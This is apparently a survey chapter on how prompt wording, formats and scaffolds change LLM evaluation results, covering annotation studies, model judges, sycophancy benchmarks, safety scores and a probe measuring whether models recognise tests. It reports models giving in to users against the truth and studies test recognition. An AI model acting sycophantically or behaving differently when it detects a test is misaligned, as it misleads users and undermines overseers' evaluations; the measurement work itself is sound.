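General instruction tuning and training on a single prompt may have opposite effects on prompt sensitivity. Qin and colleagues found more stable interactions between words in instruction-tuned models, which are trained on many kinds of requests. The PayPal model became more dependent on its prompt after training on only one kind. Knowing that a model is instruction-tuned is therefore not enough to predict whether it will handle an unfamiliar prompt template.

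Evaluators can't apply the fine-tuning correction to every model, because some companies make it difficult to fine-tune their commercial models. Evaluators can still define the labels and include solved examples in the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider a few such examples weaker preparation than the hundreds of thousands of task examples that newer models have often trained on.

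## Effects on annotation studies, model judges and safety tests

Researchers often collect labels to answer a further question, such as whether two political parties write differently about the economy. Whether they get the right answer depends on which texts the model mislabels as well as on its overall accuracy.

### How labelling errors create a group difference

In an invented example, a researcher asks whether professional critics or ordinary viewers write more positive film reviews. There are 500 reviews from each group, and in truth half of each group's reviews are positive. With the researcher's wrapper, the model tends to read the critics' restrained praise as negative and the viewers' sarcasm as positive:

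| Invented counts | Critics | Viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 250 | 250 |
| Positive reviews labelled negative | 40 | 10 |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | 10 | 40 |
| Reviews labelled positive | 220 | 280 |
| Accuracy, per cent | 90 | 90 |

The model labels 44 per cent of the critics' reviews positive and 56 per cent of the viewers'. This gap is 3.8 times its standard error, so a routine test would find a highly significant difference where none exists. With another wrapper, the model might also mislabel 50 reviews per group, but mark 25 positive reviews as negative and 25 negative reviews as positive. Accuracy would still be 90 per cent, but the labels would show no difference between the groups.

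Let *p* be the true share of positive reviews in a group, *s* the share of positive reviews that the model labels correctly, and *c* the same share for negative reviews. The measured share of positive reviews is

q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If sensitivity (*s*) or specificity (*c*) differs between the groups, the labels can show a difference that isn't there. If neither differs, the real difference is multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. With *s* = *c* = 0.9, a real difference of 7 points becomes 5.6, which is no longer significant with 500 reviews per group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that imperfect labels can bias regression coefficients and p-values, no matter how accurate the labels look.

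### Wrong conclusions in 37 annotation tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. Their 37 tasks came from 21 social science datasets and ranged from humour in short texts to ideology in party manifestos. Eighteen models, from 1-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. Some of the 199 prompts came from earlier studies or annotators' guidelines, and 72 were paraphrases.

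They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Others compare texts that contain a keyword, such as "Trump", with texts that don't. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression on the human labels and repeated it with each set of model labels. The texts stayed the same, so a model that matched every human label would have led to the same conclusions.

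A false positive means that the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't. A missed effect is the opposite, and a reversed effect is a significant difference in the wrong direction. The overall risk is

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels do show one. Dividing by 2 gives the two sets of hypotheses equal weight.

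| Per cent | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 |

Even the best model's risk is closer to that of random labels than to zero. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a real effect and its direction, the estimated effect size was off by 40 per cent on average.

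The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour and above 65 per cent for some models classifying ideology. It approached 70 per cent when the p-value was near 0.05, where changing a few labels can move a result across the threshold. More accurate labels usually lowered the risk, but in one task a model and prompt with an F1 score of 93 per cent (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels) still gave wrong conclusions for half of the hypotheses.

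The 31 per cent depends on the equal weighting and on the choice of hypotheses, about half of which came from keywords, so it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. The models are no newer than early 2025. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as free of error, although many of the datasets have only one annotator per text.

### Small average effects and room for selection

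The overall risk applies to a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt at random. Baumann and colleagues also asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every combination and reporting the most convenient one. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. Where there was a real effect, the researcher could hide it in 98.1 per cent of cases and reverse it in 68.3 per cent.

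They write that a handful of paraphrases is enough for this, but these figures come from choosing among 18 models as well, which gives 90 to 126 combinations of model and paraphrase per task. Some of those models are so weak that a reviewer might object to them. Choosing among only the seven best models could produce a false positive for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses and a missed effect for 68.1 per cent.

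The same study found that prompt choices account for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in errors. This seems to contradict these results, but the figure comes from a regression that has no variable for the choice between two paraphrases. The regression predicts whether a given combination leads to a wrong conclusion, and it explains only 15.4 per cent of the variation in errors. Of that explained variation, the presence of solved examples accounts for 0.1 per cent and the level of detail in the prompt for 0.01 per cent. The regression also controls for the accuracy of the labels, so if a better prompt reduces errors by raising accuracy, the reduction is counted as an effect of accuracy and not of the prompt.

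The choice of prompt can also strongly affect results for individual hypotheses without changing the average false-positive rate. Suppose prompt A gives false positives on 30 of 100 hypotheses and prompt B on 30 different ones. Both have a 30 per cent risk, so knowing which prompt a researcher used doesn't help predict errors. But a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the results can get a false positive on 60 of the 100. Similarly, in the real data, the seven best models have an average false-positive rate of 27 per cent, but in about 70 per cent of cases at least one combination of model and prompt gives a false positive.

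Researchers could also reach the correct conclusion for 99.2 per cent of the hypotheses without a real difference and 96.2 per cent of those with one. A reader who sees only one result therefore can't tell whether the researcher selected it.

### Human labels as a remedy

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, all of which use human labels for some of the texts. The simplest uses human labels where they exist and keeps the model's labels for the rest. This left a false-positive rate of 30 to 38 per cent. Analysing only 100 human labels lowered the rate to about 10 per cent.

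A third approach uses the human labels to correct the model's errors. In the invented example, the researcher could label 100 randomly chosen reviews from each group by hand. Among the critics' 100 reviews, the model will label on average 8 positive ones as negative and 2 negative ones as positive, so its share of positive reviews is 6 points too low. Adding 6 points to 44 per cent gives the true 50. For the viewers, the same procedure subtracts 6 points from 56, which removes the false difference. However, the correction is estimated from about ten errors per group and adds a standard error of about 3 points to each share, so a real difference of a few points becomes harder to detect.

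With 100 human labels, the most effective correction in the study, confidence-driven inference, cut the false positive rate to about 5 per cent, the level a significance test is supposed to allow. But the correction methods missed real effects at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than simply mixing human and model labels did. Researchers may accept this if they want to avoid false discoveries, but probably shouldn't if they are screening for effects to study further.

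Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels reduced the overall risk to about 20 per cent, the best result on average. The test favours this remedy because the human labels come from the set that defines the correct conclusion, so they contain no errors by definition. In the smaller datasets, 1,000 texts could also be up to 70 per cent of the data. Choosing the most accurate model on a labelled sample helped much less, lowering the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

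*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives a more favorable view of model labels. In this study, 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers repeated the annotation from 14 political science papers, all using the same codebooks. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and most of their disagreements with people were on texts where the human annotators also disagreed. Making a vague codebook clearer reduced disagreement among both people and capable models. When a text has no single correct label, a model label that differs from the human one need not be an error, and the study proposes reporting a range of results that allows for such texts.

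Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguity can't fully account for the errors they found. They also found that a model can pass a test of agreement with individual annotators and still lead to wrong conclusions. As the invented example illustrates, this can happen because agreement depends on how many labels differ, while a comparison between groups also depends on which group those labels are in.

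### Model judges with reworded prompts

Developers also use model judges to grade open-ended replies, for which no answer key exists. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts. They ran five judge models on 33 combinations of dataset and grading criterion, each with the original wording and four paraphrases, for a total of 825 conditions. Some judges answered yes or no, for example on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, while others gave marks from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10.

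People who compared the wordings rated them as asking for much the same task. To measure agreement between verdicts, the study mainly uses Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It reports several values of κ, which refer to different comparisons:

| What the comparison covers | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|
| One model, identical prompt, five runs | 0.89 |
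| Human annotators working from the different wordings | 0.80 |
| One model, five wordings, averaged over models and criteria | 0.40 |
| The headline figure for reworded prompts | 0.24 |

Subasic and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.89 to 0.24, but the fall from 0.89 to 0.40 is a better estimate of the effect of rewording. They don't explain how they pooled the data for the 0.24 figure, which probably includes disagreement between judge models as well as between wordings. On the yes-or-no tasks, they report complete overlap for only 32 per cent of items. If a single model's answers to five wordings differed on the other 68 per cent, at least one wording would be in the minority each time, so an average wording would match the majority on at most 86 per cent of items. The original wording matched it on 94.7 per cent. The original could be unusually typical, but a simpler explanation is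 that the 32 per cent includes only items on which the models also agreed with each other.

That is still a large effect. The researchers ran the judges at a temperature near zero, so the models picked the most probable token nearly every time. When the researchers raised the temperature to 0.7 and repeated an identical prompt, κ was 0.39. Rewording the instructions therefore changed the verdicts about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.7 did. The human baseline is less certain, because it ranges from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the measure of agreement.

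The yes-or-no tasks had higher raw agreement than the graded ones but a lower κ, 0.21 against 0.28. Subasic and colleagues conclude that the small number of possible answers hides an underlying instability. Another possible cause is that κ falls when one answer is rare. If a judge answers "yes" 95 per cent of the time under each of two wordings, the verdicts would agree on 90.5 per cent of items by chance alone. Actual agreement of 93 per cent then gives a κ of only 0.26, although only 7 per cent of verdicts changed. On the graded tasks, κ has a different weakness, because it treats marks of 7 and 8 as no closer than marks of 2 and 9.

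A change in verdicts matters most if it changes which model wins. The researchers had a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings. Kendall's τ between the rankings depended heavily on the task:

| Task for the judge | Mean τ | Rank positions that changed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, DailyDialog (everyday conversation) | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10.0 |
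| Overall quality, conversations with personas | 0.80 | 10.0 |
| Quality of summaries, SummEval | 0.64 | 40.0 |
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3 |

Rankings were least stable on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, where the judge only had to check correctness. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth, even though verdicts on correctness agreed better across wordings (κ of 0.47) than marks for overall quality did (0.28). A likely reason is that the four models were almost equally good on SQuAD, so small changes reordered them.

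The prompt's wording hardly affected correlation with human marks. On three datasets, the best wording raised the correlation by at most 0.02 over the original.

Averaging the marks from all five wordings raised the correlation with human marks to about 0.54 on all three datasets, from between 0.42 and 0.49 with the original wording. Subasic and colleagues instead recommend accepting a mark only if more than half of the wordings give it. This rule reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, but on the graded tasks it leaves about 41 per cent of items without a mark, and these are probably the hardest. Filling the gaps with averages gave a higher correlation than plain averaging on one dataset and a lower one on the other two.

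To save calls, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which items need more than one wording. This cut calls from five per item to about two but led to some wrong decisions. The researchers didn't test whether five runs of one wording at a higher temperature would have helped as much.

### Two hidden changes in a sycophancy test

The results of safety tests also depend on the wrapper. SycEval is a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. A scripted user objects to the model's answer, either before or after the model gives it, and the benchmark records whether the model gives in. Its developers reported that on maths problems models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer (61.75 per cent) than after it (56.52 per cent), and they attributed the gap to timing.

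Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that the templates differ in another way. In its mildest form, the objection after the answer only questions whether the model is right. The objection before the answer has to propose an alternative, since the model has not yet committed itself to anything. The researchers therefore added the missing condition, an objection after the answer that also names an alternative. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that end with the user's answer:

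| Change in follow rate, points | Naming an answer | Moving the objection before the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free replies | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free replies | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When early and late objections were matched on whether they named an answer, the early ones had less effect in three of the five cases, the reverse of the published result. SycEval also uses stronger objections, including one with an invented citation, and the two strongest name an answer whether they come early or late. For Llama-3.1-8B's free replies, adding a named answer to the two weaker kinds raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points. For the stronger kinds, it changed the rate by only a few points, as expected if naming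 is the cause.

Part of the naming effect is harmless, because most people would call it learning when a model that was wrong adopts the right answer. When Qwen2.5-3B had been wrong and the user was right, naming the answer raised the follow rate from 12.1 to 77.8 per cent. When the model had been right and the user was wrong, the rate rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. The corrected comparison doesn't completely isolate timing either. In the multiple-choice test, the user tells the model that it is wrong in the late objection, but asks why the proposed answer is correct in the early one.

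The position of the format instruction also affects measured sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues moved a request to reply with a single letter out of the user's objection and into the original question. On the same 36 items, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often, and Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often. Moving an instruction that has nothing to do with sycophancy thus shifted the gap between the two models by almost 27 points.

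The instruction's wording also changed slightly when the instruction was moved, so the researchers repeated the test on free replies with the same sentence in both positions. Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often when the instruction was in the question, and Qwen3-4B showed no effect. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently.

### Safety questions with and without answer options

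Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. One experiment gave five models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended ones. The sycophancy items ask for an opinion after the user has revealed their own:

| Replies that resist the user's opinion, per cent | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
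| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 15 points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. With only 70 items, either lead alone is uncertain, but the 30-point swing is hard to attribute to chance.

Averaged over the models, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the score by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on a test of common misconceptions and 4.8 on a test of social bias, but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 9.2 points. The scores may have moved in opposite directions because the multiple-choice options include the agreeable answer on sycophancy items and the correct answer on MMLU items. Some of each difference may also come from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice letters and a model judge graded the open-ended replies.

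### Questions split among several calls

Many products place a model inside a scaffold, a program that makes several calls to the model and combines the results. Gringras compared direct questions with three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, using six models and 60,112 scored replies. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Each of these lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, had the model break the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and gave those answers and the original question to a final call. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

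The smaller questions usually lacked the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained visible options, but hardly any of the smaller ones did. To test whether this caused the loss, Gringras took 200 items from the tests of bias and misconceptions and added the options to every call, with a note to consider them. This recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent decline in safety therefore probably came from changing the question, though the added note may also have contributed to the recovery.

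Some models' scores changed much more than the averages did. On the full set of 500 sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the average score by 0.4 points, but Claude's score fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent and Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8. This reduced Claude's lead from 38 points to 2.4. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes across the whole study but, like the prompts in the annotation tasks, it still had large effects on particular comparisons.

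One possible reason for the opposite effects is that each model writes part of its own wrapper when it breaks up the question. About half of Claude's sets of smaller questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Claude resisted the user's opinion on 18.7 per cent of items when its questions included such a mention, and on 46.0 per cent when they did not. Gringras presents this as an association, since the items that prompt such mentions may also be the ones on which it is hardest to disagree.

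Scoring rules changed the safety results too. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Claude's score by 14.7 points if unreadable replies counted as unsafe and by 10.7 if they were left out. On the benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right requests, Gringras first identified refusals by keywords and later used a model judge. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35). The judge's labels reversed two of five findings based on keywords, including a 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek that became a 3.6-point rise.

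## Separating the model's share of a score from the prompt's

In the annotation and scaffold experiments, the choice of prompt or scaffold explained little of the overall variation but greatly changed some comparisons. To measure how much such choices distort a comparison, an evaluator can use generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

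### Variance components

Suppose an evaluator runs every model with every wrapper on the same items. A *variance component* measures how much one source of variation contributes to the results, in squared points of accuracy. Only some of these sources cancel in a comparison of models:

| Source of variation | Example | Effect on a comparison of models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model is more accurate on average | The difference the evaluator wants to measure |
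| Wrapper | One wrapper helps every model equally | Cancels |
| Item | One review is hard for every model | Cancels |
| Wrapper-by-item | One wrapper makes a certain review harder for every model | Cancels |
| Model-by-wrapper | One wrapper helps some models more than others | Shrinks only with more wrappers |
| Model-by-item | One review is hard for some models only | Shrinks only with more items |
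| Remainder | Other combinations and chance | Shrinks with more of either |

Adding more items can't remove the model-by-wrapper interaction because every item uses the same wrapper. If a wrapper lowers model A's accuracy by four points more than model B's, it will do so on the next thousand items too, and the larger test will just measure the distorted gap more precisely.

A confidence interval that accounts only for variation among items will therefore become too narrow. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated tests in which the prompt and the model judge also affected the scores. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items grew.

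### The generalizability coefficient

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variation between the models' measured scores that comes from real differences between the models. With *k* wrappers and *n* items,

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × wrapper)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(remainder)/(k × n)]

G is 1 if the scores rank models perfectly and 0 if they contain no information about which model is better. In an invented example, the model component is 9 squared points, so the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. The model-by-wrapper component is 16. The last two terms together are the error from sampling items, which is 2 for each run of the test.

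| Design | Calculation | G | Chance of ranking two models correctly, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapper | 9 / (9 + 16 + 2) | 0.33 | 70 |
| One wrapper, ten times the items | 9 / (9 + 16 + 0.2) | 0.36 | 70 |
| Ten wrappers, new items for each | 9 / (9 + 1.6 + 0.2) | 0.83 | 87 |

(The last column is 1/2 + arcsin(√G)/π, which assumes that all the effects are normally distributed.)

The last two designs need the same number of model calls, but only the one with more wrappers improves the ranking much. If the evaluator reused the same items with all ten wrappers, some of the item error would remain, and G would be between 0.71 and 0.83.

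The right calculation also depends on the purpose. A company that will use only one wrapper doesn't need its results to hold for others. The interaction is then part of what it wants to measure, and G is (9 + 16) / 27 = 0.93. To improve its measurement, such a company should add more items. An evaluator who wants to know a model's absolute accuracy, and not just its rank, must also count the wrapper's average effect as error.

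Repeating the same prompt is a poor way to check how much a score depends on the prompt or the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which models rate learners' written requests. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model had a reliability of about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.74 when prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs of the same prompt on the same model raised G to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

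These components are hard to estimate from a few models. Gringras applied the method to five models and projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a larger study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest component, at about 59 per cent of the random variance.

### Thirty-six wrappers for one probe

The most complete real application concerns a measure of whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers record a model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then average each set and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. At each layer, they use AUC to measure how well this direction separates new texts of the two kinds. The model's score is the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 in any layer.

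The method doesn't specify how to announce a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 wrappers around identical tasks. The main experiment scored four Qwen2.5 models on 400 texts. These three wrappers share the same description of a supervised trial and differ only in their description of ordinary use:

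| Ordinary use described as | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

(The column headings give the number of parameters in billions.)

Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation between model size and test recognition ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. A researcher who used only one wrapper could conclude that larger models recognise tests better or worse, depending on the wrapper. Two published studies had also disagreed about the sign.

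The model accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. With one wrapper and one sample of items, G was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to just 0.021, and unlimited wrappers, with the study's own items, would raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would therefore take more of both. Noël also estimates, more optimistically, that about nine wrappers would be enough if the models really differ as much as their published scores do.

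A correlation over four models can easily be extreme by chance. To check whether the trends depended on the choice of texts, Noël split the 400 texts into random halves and calculated each wrapper's trend on both. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.87 after adjustment for the smaller samples, so the wrappers do produce different trends among these four models. We can't infer from this whether other models would show the same trends.

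Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families. The sign still depended on the wrapper, but the model's share was 3.2 per cent for Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent for OLMo-2. With so few models in each family, none of these percentages is precise.

There are several reasons not to expect such a small model share for ordinary accuracy. In a classification test, people fix the correct labels in advance, and the wrapper affects only how the model answers. In the probe study, the wrapper also determines the direction used for scoring, so changing the wrapper changes how the texts are scored. The scoring texts were also a weak test of that direction, because a classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built from shuffled labels, which carry no information about testing, reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores.

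The model's share also depends on which models the researcher compares. When Noël averaged over the wrappers, the scores of the four Qwen2.5 models had a spread of only 0.023. The model's share would be larger in a set that included both very weak and very strong models, even if the wrappers' effects were unchanged.

### Smaller prompt effects on MMLU

Messing's results for MMLU are very different from Noël's. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompt variants. All the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance of the estimated average, and differences between items within a subject category accounted for 72.2 per cent.

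These percentages describe the error in an average accuracy, which depends partly on whether the sample contains hard or easy questions. When models are compared on the same questions, the error from question difficulty cancels, so 2.7 per cent understates the relative importance of prompts for a ranking. The percentages also change with the size of the test. Messing's procedure used its calls on new items until it had covered all 200, then on new prompts. With larger numbers of calls, this roughly halved the error compared with using one prompt throughout.

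Prompt wording can also have little effect on average but a larger effect that differs from model to model. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark graded by three model judges, the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, but the interaction between the wording and the choice of judge accounted for 12.4 per cent.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, in its version of October 2026, asks how often a model's answer to the same question changes between right and wrong. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each model and benchmark, the variance splits into two parts:

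Var(Y) = variance between items + average variance within an item across prompts

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right with half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within questions is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the prompt's share is 24 per cent. But if each prompt gets ten of the 20 unstable questions right, accuracy could still be 70 per cent with every prompt. A large prompt share therefore doesn't imply a large spread in accuracy. This way of splitting the variance also describes one model at a time, so it has no model-by-prompt term and can't provide a generalizability coefficient.

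The test applies 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The word-level changes include typing errors, missing function words, and split or merged words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Other changes add a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase, and three reword the question. This table gives the largest average loss in each group:

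| Loss of accuracy, points | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Three open models lost more than GPT-5 by the paper's averages, although the paper describes GPT-5's losses as the largest. Claude scored higher than GPT-5 under all 16 conditions, including the original prompt. Its lead was 4.7 points with the original, 10.0 when the question had a new sentence structure, and 2.7 with extra spaces scattered through the text. Three of the word-level changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 2.8 points, and asking it to reason step by step reduced that loss only slightly, to 2.4.

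Some of these losses may come from replies that the scoring program could not read, since it accepted only answers inside a particular tag. On the original prompts, Claude scored 78.6 per cent, below Qwen3-32B's 81.5. Claude scored about 92 per cent in a separate analysis that left out unreadable replies, though that analysis may also have weighted the benchmarks differently.

The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version of the prompt only once, so these shares also include any random variation between runs. The prompt's share was highest on MMLU and GPQA. The researchers suggest that models have largely mastered these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them are in robustness. That seems unlikely for GPQA, which is very difficult. A better explanation would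 be that the models' answers are uncertain and so change easily when the prompt changes.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases, including cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. For most changes, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 0.94 for one swap of adjacent models. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

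The published averages also give a rough estimate of G for ordinary accuracy. For the five most accurate models (Claude, GPT-5 and three sizes of Qwen3), the model component across the 16 conditions is about 13 squared points, and the interaction, including item error, is about 5. With one wrapper, G is therefore about 0.72, far above the 0.018 in the probe study. This is higher than it would be for a single benchmark, because averaging over six partly cancels the effects that differ between them.

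### Thousands of wrappers for every item

A full analysis of variance needs results for many combinations of model, wrapper and item. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, provides about 250 million such results. It takes 100 items from each of 78 datasets and varies the prompt in five ways: 13 instructions, 7 separators between the options, 6 numbering styles, 6 orders of the options, and zero or five solved examples. These combine into 6,552 wrappers per item. The five main models are small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

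On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text, OLMoE scored anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. Such extremes could reflect a bias towards a position rather than a change in knowledge. One ordering of the answer options always puts the correct one first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100 per cent with that ordering and close to zero with one that never puts it first. Accuracy varied less when averaged over all the other settings. For Mistral-7B, for example, the choice of instruction changed average accuracy by 8 points.

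Including solved examples in the prompt consistently narrowed the range of scores across templates, but the range often still exceeded 20 points. Some items were answered incorrectly with every template, which is better evidence that a model can't solve them than a wrong answer with one template would be.

Evaluators may also be able to find a good prompt from a small sample of results. When Habba and colleagues simulated this, choosing the best instruction, separator and numbering style independently worked better than taking the best complete prompt in the sample. Each setting's average draws on many results, so it depends less on luck than the top score of a single prompt.

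### Estimating a hundred templates from a few runs

Few evaluators can afford thousands of wrappers. PromptEval, a method by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how one model's accuracy varies over a fixed list of templates from a small fraction of the calls:

1. The program picks pairs of a template and an item so that every template, and every item, occurs about equally often.
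2. It runs the model on these pairs only and marks the answers.
3. It fits a statistical model that gives each template an ease θ and each item a difficulty β.
4. It predicts the missing results, averages real and predicted results for each template, and sorts the averages to get the distribution.

In its basic form, the statistical model is the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

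With a template at θ = 0.5 and an item at β = −0.5, the model has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly. With a harder template, at θ = −0.5, its chance on the same item falls to 50 per cent. Because the templates share items, results from the other templates help estimate each template's θ. Better versions of this method also predict θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text.

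An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so testing 100 templates on one would take about 25,000 calls. PromptEval estimated the median score accurately from 200 calls and other quantiles well with a budget of two ordinary evaluations, though the extremes need more data. In a test with a model judge, it used 2 per cent of the possible calls and had an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for simple averages of the same results.

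The formula assumes that a template makes every item easier or harder by the same amount on the scale of θ and β. A template that numbers the options with Roman numerals might break this assumption by making only the questions that contain Roman numerals harder. If the formula is correct, the estimates provably approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and items grow. The program fits each model separately, so a template's effect can differ between models.

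Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models. Averaged over all 57 subjects, each model's accuracy varied little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was consistently the best. Within a single subject, accuracy varied by around 10 points for most models, and different models did best with different templates. A single template is therefore more reliable for ranking models overall than for measuring their accuracy in one subject, such as law or chemistry.

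### Mean, worst case, quantiles and spread

Which model looks better can depend on how an evaluator summarises the distribution of scores. Suppose model A scores 82 per cent with 90 templates and 42 per cent with another ten, while model B scores 77 per cent with 99 templates and 37 per cent with one. Model A has the higher mean, at 78 per cent to 76.6, but model B has the higher 5th percentile, at 77 per cent to 42.

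| Accuracy over 100 templates, per cent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78.0 | 76.6 |
| Median | 82 | 77 |
| 5 per cent quantile | 42 | 77 |
| Worst case | 42 | 37 |
| Spread, points | 40 | 40 |

The generalizability coefficient applies to the mean, which can hide failures, as it does for model A. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95 per cent quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5 per cent quantile for a user with no experience of writing prompts. Model B is far better at the 5 per cent quantile, because its single failure lies below that quantile.

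The worst-case score is attractive when a failure would have serious consequences. Cao and colleagues, whose work Brittlebench cites, argue that it gives a lower bound on a model's ability and is more informative than the mean. However, the bound holds only for the prompts tested, and the model could do worse on others. Like the Format Sensitivity Index, the worst-case score may also reflect a single template that produced unreadable replies.

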